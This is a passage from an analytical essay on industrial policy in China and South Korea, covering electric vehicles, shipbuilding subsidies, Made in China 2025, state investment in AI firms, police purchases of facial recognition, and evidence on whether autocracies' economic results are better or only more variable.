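Luo and colleagues report that officials who compete for the same promotion avoid taking up each other's policies, because doing so makes the inventor look good. The same career concerns probably explain why officials copy their superiors, since a mayor who adopts the governor's favourite industry pleases the person who decides his future. Central orders can help policies spread between rivals, because officials don't mind copying a policy when no rival will get the credit. But Luo and colleagues have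 already counted this benefit in their estimate that centralisation does China more harm than good.

Once neighbouring cities have chosen the same industry, they have a reason to keep each other's products out. Chen, Liu and Song, in *Decentralized Industrial Policy*, show that a province can gain by making what it used to buy from other provinces, even though the country would do better to promote industries that supply many other industries. A battery factory that takes customers from a competitor in the next province adds local jobs and tax revenue but may bring the country no net gain.

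### Electric vehicles

Electric vehicles show both the strengths and weaknesses of this arrangement. The central government chose to promote them because Chinese carmakers were decades behind in petrol engines, and electric cars offered a chance to compete without catching up. In 2009 it began a trial called "Ten Cities, Thousand Vehicles", in which each city was to put a thousand electric vehicles a year on its roads, and soon extended it to 25 cities. In 2014 Xi Jinping said that these vehicles were the only way for China to become a strong car-making country.

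Cities chose the methods and, to a large extent, the companies. Shenzhen bought electric buses from BYD, a local battery maker that had moved into cars, and by the end of 2017 the city's whole fleet of about 16,000 buses was electric. Shanghai let Tesla build the first wholly foreign-owned car factory in China. Hefei, the capital of a relatively poor inland province, led a 7 billion yuan investment in the start-up Nio in 2020, when the company was close to running out of money. A ministry in Beijing would probably not have made all three choices, and it might well have picked a large state-owned carmaker instead.

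Cities also protected local carmakers. Beijing, whose local state-owned firm made fully electric cars, refused local subsidies to plug-in hybrids, a BYD speciality, although national rules supported them. Shanghai, whose local firm made hybrids, subsidised them. By 2013 the problem was serious enough for central ministries to require cities in the national scheme to take at least 30 per cent of their vehicles from outside brands, a sign that the leadership could not simply impose its will on cities.

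By 2019 nearly 500 companies had registered to make electric vehicles, and many never sold one. Byton, a Nanjing start-up, spent several years and a great deal of money on a luxury car, then suspended operations in 2020 without having delivered any to customers. But the survivors became very good. By 2024 nearly half of the new passenger cars sold in China were electric or plug-in hybrid, and in 2025 BYD overtook Tesla as the world's largest seller of fully electric cars.

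Local plans that are each sensible can add up to too many factories. Suppose the country will buy 10 million electric cars a year, and each of twenty provinces expects to win a tenth of the market. Together they build enough capacity for 20 million. Provinces whose carmakers sell less than expected still have workers to employ and loans to repay, so they help those carmakers stay open. Kornai's soft budget constraint has therefore persisted in an industry of mostly private companies.

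China's car factories ran at about 72 per cent of capacity in 2024 according to official statistics, while the consultancy AlixPartners estimated 50 per cent. AlixPartners also counted 129 brands selling electric and hybrid cars that year and expected only 15 to be financially viable by 2030. Carmakers cut prices to keep their spare capacity in use. A price war that began in earnest in early 2023 was still going in May 2025, when BYD cut some prices by as much as 34 per cent. Carmakers passed part of the cost on to suppliers by paying them months late.

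The campaign passes the most demanding of the usual tests of effectiveness, because China reached the world frontier. Whether it did so at a reasonable opportunity cost depends partly on whether one counts the failed companies as waste or as part of what it took to find BYD. They were surely some of both. Nobody could have known in 2009 which firms would win, so a good number of the failures were useful. Keeping the losing firms alive after customers had chosen is much harder to defend.

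### Xi's complaint and the drive against excess competition

In July 2025 Xi complained to a conference on urban policy that new local projects always involved AI, computing power and electric vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, put the remark on its front page.

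Local officials could fairly have answered that they were following central instructions. Analysts cited by Chinascope, a website that translates Chinese news, traced the local investment to the central government's own request. In April 2025 the leadership called for overall plans to build more computing infrastructure and for fiscal and purchasing policies to support AI, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Overall plans did not require a data centre in every province, but an ambitious governor who heard that call had little reason to conclude that his own province should stay out. Some local governments built data centres that few customers used.

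Officials call the wider problem "involution", meaning competition that exhausts everyone and gets nobody ahead. The centre took several steps against it. The cabinet promised to curb irrational competition among electric carmakers and make them pay suppliers within 60 days, according to Particle.news' *Xi Jinping Orders Discipline in EV and AI Expansion to Tackle Overcapacity*. A revised competition law, in force from October 2025, forbids large companies to use their position to delay payments to small ones. The planning agency told provinces in August to coordinate their AI plans and avoid following the crowd. In October the Party left electric vehicles off the list of strategic emerging industries in its proposals for the next five-year plan. They had been on such lists for more than a decade.

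Dropping an industry from the list is probably the strongest of these measures, because it changes what an official gains by backing that industry. But he then looks for another listed industry to back. In November 2025 the planning agency warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots, where more than 150 companies were already making similar products. Officials also want factories for the tax revenue, since local governments receive a share of value-added tax that depends largely on where goods are made rather than where people buy them. A mayor may therefore prefer an unprofitable car plant in his own city to a profitable one elsewhere.

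The episode is evidence against the view that China operates as a single chain of command. The central government easily got provinces to start, but it struggled to get them to stop or to agree among themselves which of them should.

### Smart authoritarianism and its limits

The political scientist Jennifer Lind argues that China escaped the "king's dilemma" between control and growth through "smart authoritarianism". A smart authoritarian leader wants to stay in power but knows that the usual tools, such as mass terror, sealed borders and state ownership of everything, would ruin the economy, so he uses more selective ones. For example, he lets people argue about engineering but not organise a rival party. Singapore is an earlier example of smart authoritarianism. The freedom of Chinese cities to back their own carmakers fits this account well, as does BYD's freedom to prove other carmakers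 wrong.

It is unclear how much of this local freedom was deliberate. Some of it existed because the centre could not supervise local officials, as the protected car markets suggest. A leader who left innovators alone only because he could not control them may stop doing so once he can, whereas one who did so by choice may continue.

Critics of Lind's view say that room for initiative has narrowed under Xi, and the evidence of this within the bureaucracy is strong. Before 2013, officials who pioneered new policies were more likely to win promotion. Luo and colleagues find that promotion has since gone to those who carry out central policies most actively, and that localities became almost three times as likely to adopt central policies. VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy*, a summary of the same research, adds that local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word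 for word. Fang and colleagues find that cities began to follow their superiors' choice of industries more closely from 2013.

The number of policy trials that ministries began each year also fell, from 76 in 2013 to just over half that by 2020. Wang and Yang attribute part of the fall to ministries taking direct control of their local branches, including the staff and budgets that local governments used to manage. In Qian and colleagues' terms, parts of the Chinese state have become more like the Soviet one.

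Private businesses also faced sudden interventions. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. The next year they fined Alibaba, an online retailer Ma also founded, 18 billion yuan, and banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects. Lind's defenders can reply that a smart authoritarian corrects himself, since Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, in February 2025, and a law promising private firms fairer treatment took effect that May.

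The success of Chinese technology under Xi doesn't settle the matter, because companies take years to grow. BYD was founded in 1995 and the battery maker CATL in 2011, both before Xi took power. DeepSeek is harder for the critics to explain. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023, a decade after the centre began to tighten control, and funded it through his hedge fund rather than a government programme. It seems to have had considerable freedom while few officials were paying attention. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek became famous, *The Information* reported that some of its employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company was holding their passports.

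## What measured industrial campaigns gained and cost

China's electric car campaign ended with a world-leading industry, but some of that growth would have happened anyway, and the money and engineers could have been used for something else. Counting the cars, ships or data centres built during a campaign therefore does not show how much the campaign achieved.

Suppose a country that builds 100 ships a year starts a campaign costing 10 billion yuan, and then builds 300. If rising world trade would have brought it to 220 without help, the campaign added 80 ships, not 200. Suppose those 80 ships are worth 3 billion yuan to the country after all other costs, and the government could have spent the 10 billion on rural clinics worth 12 billion. The campaign has then tripled output and left the country 9 billion yuan worse off. In general,

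net gain = (result with the campaign − result without it) − value of the best other use of the resources

Rural clinics are a realistic alternative use of the money. Yang writes that the Chinese government uses nationalism to win support for projects that display technological prowess, while health care and children's services in the countryside are short of money. But nobody can observe what would have happened without a campaign, so economists must estimate it, and their results depend heavily on the method they use.

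### Chinese shipbuilding

In 2002, when China built less than 10 per cent of the world's ships, its premier said he hoped the country would be the largest producer by 2015. A 2006 plan set targets of 15 million deadweight tons a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015 (deadweight is the weight a ship can carry). The industry met both targets several years early, and by 2009 China was the world's largest shipbuilder.

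Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimated what this cost. They used quarterly records from 1998 to early 2014 for 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean shipyards, together with Chinese data on each yard's equipment and owners. They had no record of the subsidies, which governments tend to hide because trade agreements forbid many of them, so they inferred them from how the shipyards behaved.

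A yard that wants to make a profit takes orders up to the point where

P + q × (dP/dq) = MC

P is the price of a ship, q is the yard's output, and dP/dq is the change in price when the yard builds one more unit, which is small and negative. MC is the cost of that extra unit. Price and output are on record, and dP/dq comes from an estimate of demand, so the equation gives MC. If Chinese yards suddenly behave as though building ships has become cheaper, and neither steel prices nor better equipment explains the change, the economists treat the difference as a subsidy. They apply similar reasoning to yards' investment and to the opening of new yards.

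They then simulated the world industry with and without the subsidies. For 2006–13 they found:

| | With subsidies | Without subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| New Chinese yards | 143 | 64 |
| Chinese yards that closed | 38 | 43 |
| Investment by Chinese yards (billion yuan) | 80 | 33 |
| China's share of the world market | 42% | 29% |
| South Korea's share | 39% | 48% |
| Japan's share | 20% | 23% |

The subsidies came to about 624 billion yuan, or $91 billion, nearly half of what the Chinese industry earned from selling ships in those years. About 70 per cent of the extra Chinese production replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would have built, and the rest added to the world's output.

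The return on this spending was much less impressive than the market share. Barwick and colleagues found that Chinese shipbuilders earned only 18 yuan in extra long-run profit for every 100 yuan of subsidy, a return of 18 per cent. High-cost yards used up much of the rest, and some of it went to shipowners through lower prices. Most of those shipowners were foreign, so counting the benefit to Chinese ones raises the return only to 24 per cent.

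The economists estimated these figures with a model because they did not observe the subsidies directly. The estimate for new yards is particularly indirect, since they inferred it from how many yards opened and how much a yard was worth. Part of that subsidy may have been faster permits, which cost the government little, although the economists found that this made only a modest difference. They also assumed that firms expected the support to be permanent. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for the industry's profits to have covered the subsidies.

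### Which subsidies wasted least

The government's production subsidies for shipbuilding, such as cheap steel and loans to buyers, made each ship cheaper to build or easier to sell. Its investment subsidies included low-interest loans for equipment. Its entry subsidies made it cheaper to open a yard. One example was free coastal land, which the American Economic Association's *The returns to industrial policy* (2025) mentions.

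| Type of subsidy | Amount, 2006–13 (billion yuan) | Return if used alone | Share going to the more efficient half of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 431 | 32% | 49% |
| Production | 156 | 50% | 82% |
| Investment | 37 | 74% | 68% |

The government thus spent the most on the least effective type of subsidy. Production subsidies favour efficient yards, because those yards build more ships, whereas cheap land mainly attracts people who could not run a profitable shipyard without it. Combining all three types of subsidy did worse than using any one alone, because the production and investment subsidies kept the weak newcomers in business.

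Timing also made a large difference. Barwick and colleagues simulated spending the same amount on production and investment subsidies in the boom of 2006–08 or in the slump of 2009–13. The return was 38 per cent in the boom and 70 per cent in the slump. Good docks are already busy during a boom, so extra ships have to come from overtime and inferior yards. A slump leaves good docks empty and fewer high-cost firms to collect the money. In practice, the government paid out 90 per cent of its subsidies during the boom.

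In 2009 the government stopped approving new yards, and from 2013 it drew up a "White List" of firms to prioritise for support. Selecting firms was sensible, because in the model subsidising the 56 most profitable yards returned 71 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for subsidising them all. But of the 56 White List firms that the economists could identify, only 31 were among the 56 most profitable, and the government tended to favour state-owned companies. The economists suggest that officials lacked information or that interest groups influenced them. The central government could see that there were too many yards, but it was less successful at choosing which to keep.

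In the model, support also worked better when it ended on a fixed date, ideally after three to five years. A shorter programme gave firms too little time to build up equipment, while a longer one protected yards that should have closed. All these better-designed policies still returned less than 100 per cent. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur report in *Industrial Policy* that shipbuilding programmes before China's, in Europe, Japan and South Korea, had mixed success.

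### South Korea under Park

South Korea's drive to build heavy industry is the most encouraging of these cases for supporters of state campaigns. In 1969 President Nixon announced that America's Asian allies would have to do more of their own fighting. South Korea had no arms industry, while North Korea had been building one for years. The South's early attempts to make weapons failed, partly because the materials were poor. In late 1972 President Park Chung-hee gave himself dictatorial powers, and the following January he launched a campaign to develop steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.

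Park's government directed cheap loans to these industries, cut their taxes and let them import equipment with little or no duty. "Policy loans", whose interest rates averaged 5 percentage points below the benchmark, made up half of all domestic credit. After Park was assassinated in 1979, his successors, also autocrats, dismantled most of the special support.

Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared the targeted industries with the rest of South Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. His method, called difference-in-differences, measures

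effect = (targeted industries after − before) − (other industries after − before)

where "before" means 1972 and the figures are logarithms, so that the differences represent proportional growth. The comparison removes anything that helped all of manufacturing equally, such as a better-educated workforce. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at similar rates, and Lane found that they had done so before 1973.

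After 1973, output in the targeted industries was on average 128 per cent higher than growth in other industries would predict. If the others had doubled their output, for example, the targeted ones would have more than quadrupled theirs. Value added per worker was about 17 per cent higher and prices were nearly 10 per cent lower. The government had wanted heavy industry to provide half of exports by 1980, and its share passed half by 1983.

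The gains lasted after the support ended. The targeted industries kept their lead in output through the mid-1980s, and their export position kept improving. In 1980–86 their factories were up to 6 per cent more productive than others. Industries that bought a lot of steel, chemicals or other targeted products also grew faster and later exported more. Much of this gain did not yet show in 1979 exports. Chinese shipyards, by contrast, showed no sign of lower costs as they gained experience, perhaps because bulk carriers and tankers were already mature technology.

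Lane gives two reasons to doubt that South Korea's planners simply chose industries that were about to succeed. Foreign lenders did not expect these industries to succeed, and the World Bank had refused to finance a steel mill because it saw no comparative advantage in Korean steel. Lane also found that the targeted industries improved their export position more in South Korea than the same industries did in other countries. Still, the planners had some basis for their choices. They picked goods that seemed within their technical reach and borrowed parts of their plan from one that Japan had adopted in 1958.

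The study's main omission is the cost of the campaign. Lane says he did not measure this or the campaign's effect on the whole economy. Investment in other industries did not fall, but it might have risen faster if they had received the cheap loans. His results show that the campaign changed what South Korea could make, but not that it was the best use of the country's savings.

### Made in China 2025 and the wider bill

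In 2015 China launched Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade ten industries, including robotics, aircraft and information technology. One of its best-known targets was for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 per cent of core components and materials by 2025. In April 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reviewed more than 260 goals associated with the plan and judged that China had achieved over 86 per cent of them.

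In a 2022 working paper, *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, Lee Branstetter and Guangwei Li examined whether the plan benefited the companies it covered. They compared covered firms with others before and after the plan's launch, using the financial reports of companies listed on China's stock markets. The covered firms received more innovation subsidies, but there was little statistical evidence that they became more productive or profitable, spent more of their own money on research, or obtained more patents.

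The study may have missed an effect. It covered only the first few years of a ten-year plan, and the benefits of research can take longer than that to appear, as the South Korean exports did. It also left out unlisted companies, including Huawei, one of China's most important technology firms. But the result fits an earlier finding by the same two economists and Mengjia Ren. Between 2007 and 2018, direct subsidies to listed Chinese companies went, if anything, to the less productive ones, and productivity afterwards grew more slowly in the firms that received them.

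In a working paper published by the International Monetary Fund in August 2025, Daniel Garcia-Macia, Siddharth Kothari and Yifan Tao estimated the total fiscal cost of Chinese industrial policy at about 4 per cent of GDP a year. Roughly half was cash subsidies, and most of the rest was tax breaks, with smaller amounts for cheap land and credit. Using a model of the economy, they estimated that industrial policy lowered the country's overall productivity by about 1.2 per cent because it drew workers and capital away from better uses.

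These two percentages measure different things, so adding them together would be a mistake. Suppose a worker would produce goods worth 100 yuan a day in a toy factory but only 80 in a robot factory. With a subsidy of 30 yuan, the robot factory can outbid the toy factory for him. The government spends 30 yuan, but the country loses only 20, because the other 10 goes to the factory or the worker. The 4 per cent corresponds to the 30 yuan the government spends, and the 1.2 per cent to the 20 yuan the country loses.

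This type of estimate measures current waste better than future benefits. If the robot factory improves with experience and is worth 150 yuan a day to the country in ten years, the loss of 20 may have been a good investment. A similar calculation for South Korea in 1975 might have missed much of the benefit Lane later found. But few countries have spent so large a share of GDP this way, and China would need a great many successes to justify the spending.

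### State money in AI companies

Chinese governments also invest in AI by buying shares in young companies, as venture capital funds do. Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman collected data on these investments for their 2024 paper *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. Between 2000 and 2023, central and local government funds invested about $912 billion in companies of all kinds. About $184 billion of this went to some 9,600 AI companies.

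The economists compared these funds with private Chinese ones. Private funds concentrated on a few cities, while government funds spread their money more widely. Government funds also chose companies that looked less promising, judged by their performance before the investment, a pattern similar to the White List. However, these companies went on to grow faster than those backed by private funds.

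One explanation is that local officials knew things about companies that outside investors didn't. A city government may have dealt with a company's founders for years, while an investor in Beijing or Shanghai has only seen their accounts. Private funds often invested in the same companies after the government did, which suggests they thought its choices were informative. They were especially likely to follow when a company had a weak record and the government of its own city had backed it, which is when local knowledge would have been most useful.

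However, a city government can also make its own prediction come true by giving the company cheap offices, buying its software and helping it get permits. A private investor would be wise to follow such a government even if the officials knew nothing about AI. The study therefore gives good evidence that private funds could learn something useful from state investments, but less evidence that officials were good at spotting technology.

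It does not show whether the $184 billion was well spent either. A company can grow fast without producing a good return on the investment, especially if it is small and has just received public money. To judge the investments, one would need to know what they were eventually worth and how the companies would have done without them.

### Police demand for facial recognition

The state has also influenced AI by buying it. Chinese police forces buy facial recognition software, and the supplier may get access to huge amounts of surveillance video. It can use that video to improve its software, then sell a version to shops or banks. Unlike most goods, data and software can serve the police without leaving less for the company's other customers.

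In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether access to police data mattered. They compared companies with contracts from police forces that had many cameras, and so much more data, to companies with contracts from forces that had few. Comparing companies with and without police contracts would not have been enough, because the police presumably choose good companies. After the contracts began, the companies with access to more data developed substantially more software for commercial customers.

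The three economists and Andrew Kao studied the same industry in another paper that year, *AI-tocracy*. Besides the decline in unrest mentioned earlier, they found that local police bought more of the software after unrest broke out. Companies released about 49 per cent more software products in the two years after they first won a government contract. In this case, a purchase the state made to protect itself also encouraged commercial innovation.

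Both studies measure innovation mainly by counting software products, some of which may have been minor. Neither puts a value on what else the police could have bought or on the freedom that people lost. Facial recognition is also unusually well suited to this arrangement, because the police wanted roughly what commercial customers wanted and held the data needed to build it. A company that builds a ministry's program for checking official documents may gain much less that it can sell elsewhere.

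### Success on one standard and failure on another

| Case | Did it meet its target? | Was it worth the opportunity cost? | Did it reach the world frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese shipbuilding | Yes, years early | Not judged by profits | Largest producer, but Japan and South Korea kept most of the know-how for the latest ships |
| South Korean heavy industry | Yes, up to three years late for exports | Unknown, though the gains lasted | Competitive abroad by the 1980s |
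| Made in China 2025 | Mostly, by one newspaper's count | Little sign of it in listed firms' early results | In electric vehicles, but not in the most advanced chips |
| Chinese industrial policy as a whole | It had no single target | Probably not, if one counts only current productivity | In some industries |
| Government venture capital in AI | It had no clear common target | Unknown | Not measured |
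| Police purchases of facial recognition | Yes, if the aim was to reduce unrest | Unknown, with a commercial benefit | Yes, with Chinese firms near the top of American government tests in the late 2010s |

Shipbuilding is the clearest example of a campaign that met its target but was still a poor investment. A government could reply that profit was not its aim. Barwick and colleagues found that the larger world fleet lowered freight rates for bulk carriers by about 6 per cent and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion. Comparing those two sums overstates the benefit, because extra trade is not all gain. A country that exports $100 of toys may have spent $95 making them. On these rough figures, each extra dollar of trade would have to be worth about 8 cents to China to cover the subsidies. That is possible, but the economists did not estimate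 how much China gained from each dollar.

Warships may be another reason for the subsidies. Thirteen yards owned by China's two big state shipbuilders make both naval and commercial ships, and their deliveries of both rose several-fold between 2006 and 2013. The evidence that the subsidies helped the navy is only suggestive. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists add that China may have wanted to be the world's number one for its own sake.

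A government can reasonably accept a poor financial return from an industrial campaign when it needs something it could not count on buying in a crisis, and when the campaign can deliver it in time. South Korea had a good case on the first point in 1973, since it faced an armed neighbour and could no longer rely on American troops. The strategic benefit must also be worth at least as much as the money lost. Chinese shipbuilding would have to provide about 82 yuan of strategic benefit for every 100 yuan of subsidy, or a little less counting the gain to Chinese shipowners.

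Even then, the government should choose the cheapest way to reach its goal. Production and investment subsidies each brought in about 1.5 yuan of extra sales for every yuan spent, so a leadership that cared only about the industry's size could defend them. Entry subsidies were wasteful even on that measure. They took more than two-thirds of the money, and a government that wanted only to overtake Japan and South Korea would probably have done better to spend it on existing yards.

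## Whether autocracies perform better or only less predictably

South Korea's heavy industries kept growing after their special support ended, while Chinese shipbuilders earned back less than a fifth of their subsidies. Autocrats ran both campaigns, and such mixed results could mean that autocracies do better or worse than democracies on average, that their results vary more, or both.

### One bet or ten

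Imagine a country that has to choose between several new technologies, where anybody who chooses has a 30 per cent chance of being right. In one version, the leader picks a technology and commits the whole country to it. In the other, ten provinces choose independently, each with a tenth of the money. On average, 30 per cent of the money goes to the right technology in both versions. But the leader is right only 30 per cent of the time, while the chance that at least one province is right is

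1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent

One success matters much more if the other provinces can copy it, as they can after a successful policy trial, and copying then also raises their average performance. Copying before anybody knows what works makes it less likely that any province succeeds. If the provinces form two blocs and each bloc makes a single choice, the chance that at least one is right falls to 51 per cent. If they all follow the same central list, the chance is back to 30 per cent. A single leader can also try several approaches at once, as General Groves did when he paid for several ways of enriching uranium.

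The single leader has an advantage when a technology needs a large commitment to work at all. The table shows the chance that such a technology succeeds if it needs the resources of several provinces and the provinces do not coordinate.

| Provinces' worth of resources needed | One leader | Ten independent provinces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 97% |
| 3 | 30% | 62% |
| 4 | 30% | 35% |
| 5 | 30% | 15% |
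| 10 | 30% | Less than 0.001% |

The leader has the better odds once success requires half the country's resources. If it requires all of them, only a leader who commits the whole country has a realistic chance, though he still fails 70 per cent of the time. The provinces could also run small trials first and then pool their money into the approach that did best, so the leader's advantage is greatest when nobody can test the technology on a small scale.

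### Who picks the managers

Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, reach a similar result for the choice of people. In their model, the head of each organisation chooses his own successor and all his subordinates' successors. A good head picks a good manager with probability q₁, and a bad head does so with a lower probability, q₂. An economy is more centralised if more of its managers work in large organisations. In the long run, the variance of the number of good managers is

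V = N[h·z₁z₂(q₁ − q₂)² + z₁q₁(1 − q₁) + z₂q₂(1 − q₂)]

N is the number of managers, z₁ is the chance that a head is good, and z₂ is the chance that a head is bad. h is the size of the organisation in which the average manager works. Centralisation raises h and changes nothing else in the formula. It leaves the average number of good managers at Nz₁ but makes the number vary more.

If q₁ is 70 per cent and q₂ is 30 per cent, half of all heads are good in the long run. Ten managers will then include five good ones on average, whether they work in one organisation or each run their own. The variance in the number of good managers is 6.1 in the single organisation and 2.5 across the ten separate ones. The chance that all ten are bad is 1.4 per cent in the single organisation and 0.1 per cent across the separate ones, and the chances that all ten are good are the same.

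This result concerns only the spread of outcomes. In Sah and Stiglitz's other results, average output depends on how much each extra good manager adds. If each adds less than the last, the wider spread under centralisation lowers average output, so centralisation does worse. Centralisation does better if each adds more than the last, and an extreme example is a technology that works only with the whole country's support.

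They also consider managers who approve projects, where a centralised economy requires two managers to agree and a decentralised one lets either go ahead alone. If good and bad managers approve the same share of projects, the decentralised economy earns more when that share is below half, because a second strict manager would block too many good projects. When the share is above half, the centralised economy earns more because a second check is useful.

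Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, applies the argument about spread to governments. He compares a dictator to an investment manager who looks after a whole fortune. Dividing the money among many managers of similar ability gives the same expected return with less variation. A centralised country may get a Lee Kuan Yew, who made Singapore rich, or an Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda. Sah does not claim that centralised and decentralised countries have the same average performance, since coordination and economies of scale might favour centralisation.

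He also points out that centralisation can lower a country's average performance over time. If one bad ruler does enough damage, for example by destroying the country's credit abroad, his successors may need many years to repair it. Centralised countries are more likely to suffer damage this severe.

Sah doubts that careful selection can make up for having few decision-makers. A defender of centralisation could argue that people take more care over choosing a ruler when so much depends on him, and imperial China used elaborate examinations to select a small number of powerful officials. But Sah argues that candidates learn to pass such tests through coaching, and that nobody can foresee which abilities a country will need. A larger number of decision-makers is more likely to include someone with the right ones. For example, when photocopying became feasible, Xerox saw its potential but almost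 every other major office equipment company did not.

### Growth after a leader dies

Testing whether leaders affect economic growth is difficult because a bad economy can bring a leader down. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) therefore studied 57 national leaders who died in office after the Second World War, of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths seldom depends on the economy. It compared growth in income per person in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

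Growth always fluctuates, so some change would be normal even if leaders did not matter. Jones and Olken calculated J, which compares the variance of the changes around leaders' deaths with the variance one would otherwise expect. J should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, and they found 1.312. They then estimated the effect of leader quality, θ, as

θ = σ√((J − 1)/T)

where σ is the usual yearly variation in growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five-year period. This gives about 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points to yearly growth. For autocrats J was 1.621 and the effect was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. When the economists pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes.

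Across all the deaths, the average change in growth was almost zero. Growth rose by 0.4 percentage points after autocrats died and fell by 0.5 after democratic leaders died, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leaders' deaths sped up growth in some countries and slowed it in others, as one would expect if autocracy mainly affects how much growth varies.

Leaders matter, but good ones are hard to recognise. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to measure the contribution of individual leaders and found that few had a statistically significant effect.

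### The average difference

Many earlier studies found that democracy had no effect on growth or a slightly negative one. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, argue that some of them mishandled timing. Countries tend to become democracies after a slump, so a fair comparison must allow for the slump. Acemoglu and colleagues used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it, and estimated

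yₜ = βDₜ + γ₁yₜ₋₁ + γ₂yₜ₋₂ + γ₃yₜ₋₃ + γ₄yₜ₋₄ + country effect + year effect + error

Here y is the logarithm of GDP per person, and D is 1 in a democracy and 0 otherwise. The four earlier values of y account for the slump, and the country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries. They found that β was 0.787 per cent and that the four γs added up to 0.963. In other words, democracy adds a little under 1 per cent in the first year, and most of each gain carries over into later years. The long-run gain is

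0.787 / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21 per cent

Most of the gain arrives within 25 to 30 years. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 7 to 35 per cent. It also assumes that countries that became democracies would not have grown unusually fast anyway, which Acemoglu and colleagues accept is a strong assumption. To reduce this problem, they used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict when a country's regime would change, and found a gain of about 25 per cent after 25 years.

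Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, applied the same basic method to eight ways of classifying autocracies and found that autocracy significantly reduced income under five of them. Any penalty was concentrated in "personalist" autocracies, in which one person or a small elite holds power. They found no robust difference between democracies and autocracies with stronger institutions, such as Singapore under its ruling party. In the raw data, yearly growth averaged 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones.

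Autocracies may also do better at some things than at overall growth. Gerring, Gjerløw and Knutsen (2020), in *Regimes and Industrialization*, examined 200 years of data and concluded that industrialisation is one of the few areas in which autocracies may have a significant advantage. This finding fits the Soviet and South Korean cases, and it is a reason not to judge a campaign to build factories by national growth.

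### How much autocracies vary

The evidence on how much autocracies' economic performance varies is more consistent than the evidence on their average performance. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen 2018) used data on 184 countries, some of it going back to 1789, and found that growth varied more among autocracies than among democracies over both short and long periods. Under autocracy, growth also varied more within the same country over time, so differences between countries do not fully explain the pattern. The paper cites earlier lists of "growth miracles" and "growth disasters" between 1950 and 1990, and autocracies dominate both.

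The differences among autocracies may matter more than the average difference between autocracy and democracy. A 20 per cent gain over 25 years is about 0.7 percentage points a year, a third of the 2.1 points that Jones and Olken attribute to a better autocrat. The two estimates come from different samples and methods, so the comparison is rough.

Inflated official figures complicate all these studies. If autocracies overstate growth by about 35 per cent, as the night-lights study estimated, the true figure for institutionalised autocracies would be about 1.7 per cent rather than 2.31, and their growth would no longer look close to that of democracies. Exaggeration also widens the spread, so a real gap of 4 points between two autocracies would be reported as 5.4. But it does not explain the growth disasters well, because a government has no obvious reason to make a slump look worse.

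Jones and Olken's test is less vulnerable to exaggerated growth figures because it compares each country with its own past. Exaggerating growth by the same proportion every year would make an existing effect of leaders look larger but could not create one. But a new ruler who exaggerated more than his predecessor could look like a better manager of the economy.

### Why famous successes mislead

The Soviet atomic bomb is much more famous than the failed Soviet Moon rocket, and such differences in publicity can badly distort estimates of how often state campaigns succeed. Suppose autocracies run 100 campaigns and 30 succeed. If the public hears about nine in ten of the successes but only one in ten of the failures, it knows of 27 successes and 7 failures, and the success rate appears to be 79 per cent instead of 30. The error is probably smaller for democracies, which find it harder to hide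 failures such as Japan's Fifth Generation project.

If autocracies' results varied widely, they would include spectacular successes even if the average were low, so the successes alone don't show that autocracies perform better. Sah describes a similar mistake in debates about development. People cited South Korea and Singapore as evidence that poor countries need centralised power, but most poor countries already had it, and most of those that had it did badly. Critics of autocracy can make the opposite mistake by judging every campaign by the Great Leap Forward.

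Treating China since 1978 as the typical autocracy is another selection error. Yang puts China's average growth since 1980 at 9.01 per cent a year and presents its economic success as a break with earlier autocracies, including the Soviet Union, North Korea and China under Mao. In Jones and Olken's data, which end in 2000, Chinese income per person grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. The Communist Party ruled throughout, so autocracy alone cannot explain the improvement.

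### What a forecaster can infer from regime type

A forecaster who knows only that a country is an autocracy should predict slightly lower growth than for a democracy and allow for a much wider range of outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that yearly growth follows a bell curve in both kinds of country. Democracies average 2.4 per cent and autocracies 1.9 per cent, with invented standard deviations of 3 and 6 points respectively. A randomly chosen autocracy would then grow faster than a randomly chosen democracy 47 per cent of the time. It would be about five times as likely to grow by more than 8 per cent and about ten times as likely to shrink by more than 4 per cent.

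For a government worried about a rival, the rival's chance of unusual success may matter more than the average result. Evidence that autocracies grow more slowly should not reassure that government much, because they could still have a higher chance of extraordinary success. A country's regime type is not enough to predict whether it will do extremely well or extremely badly.

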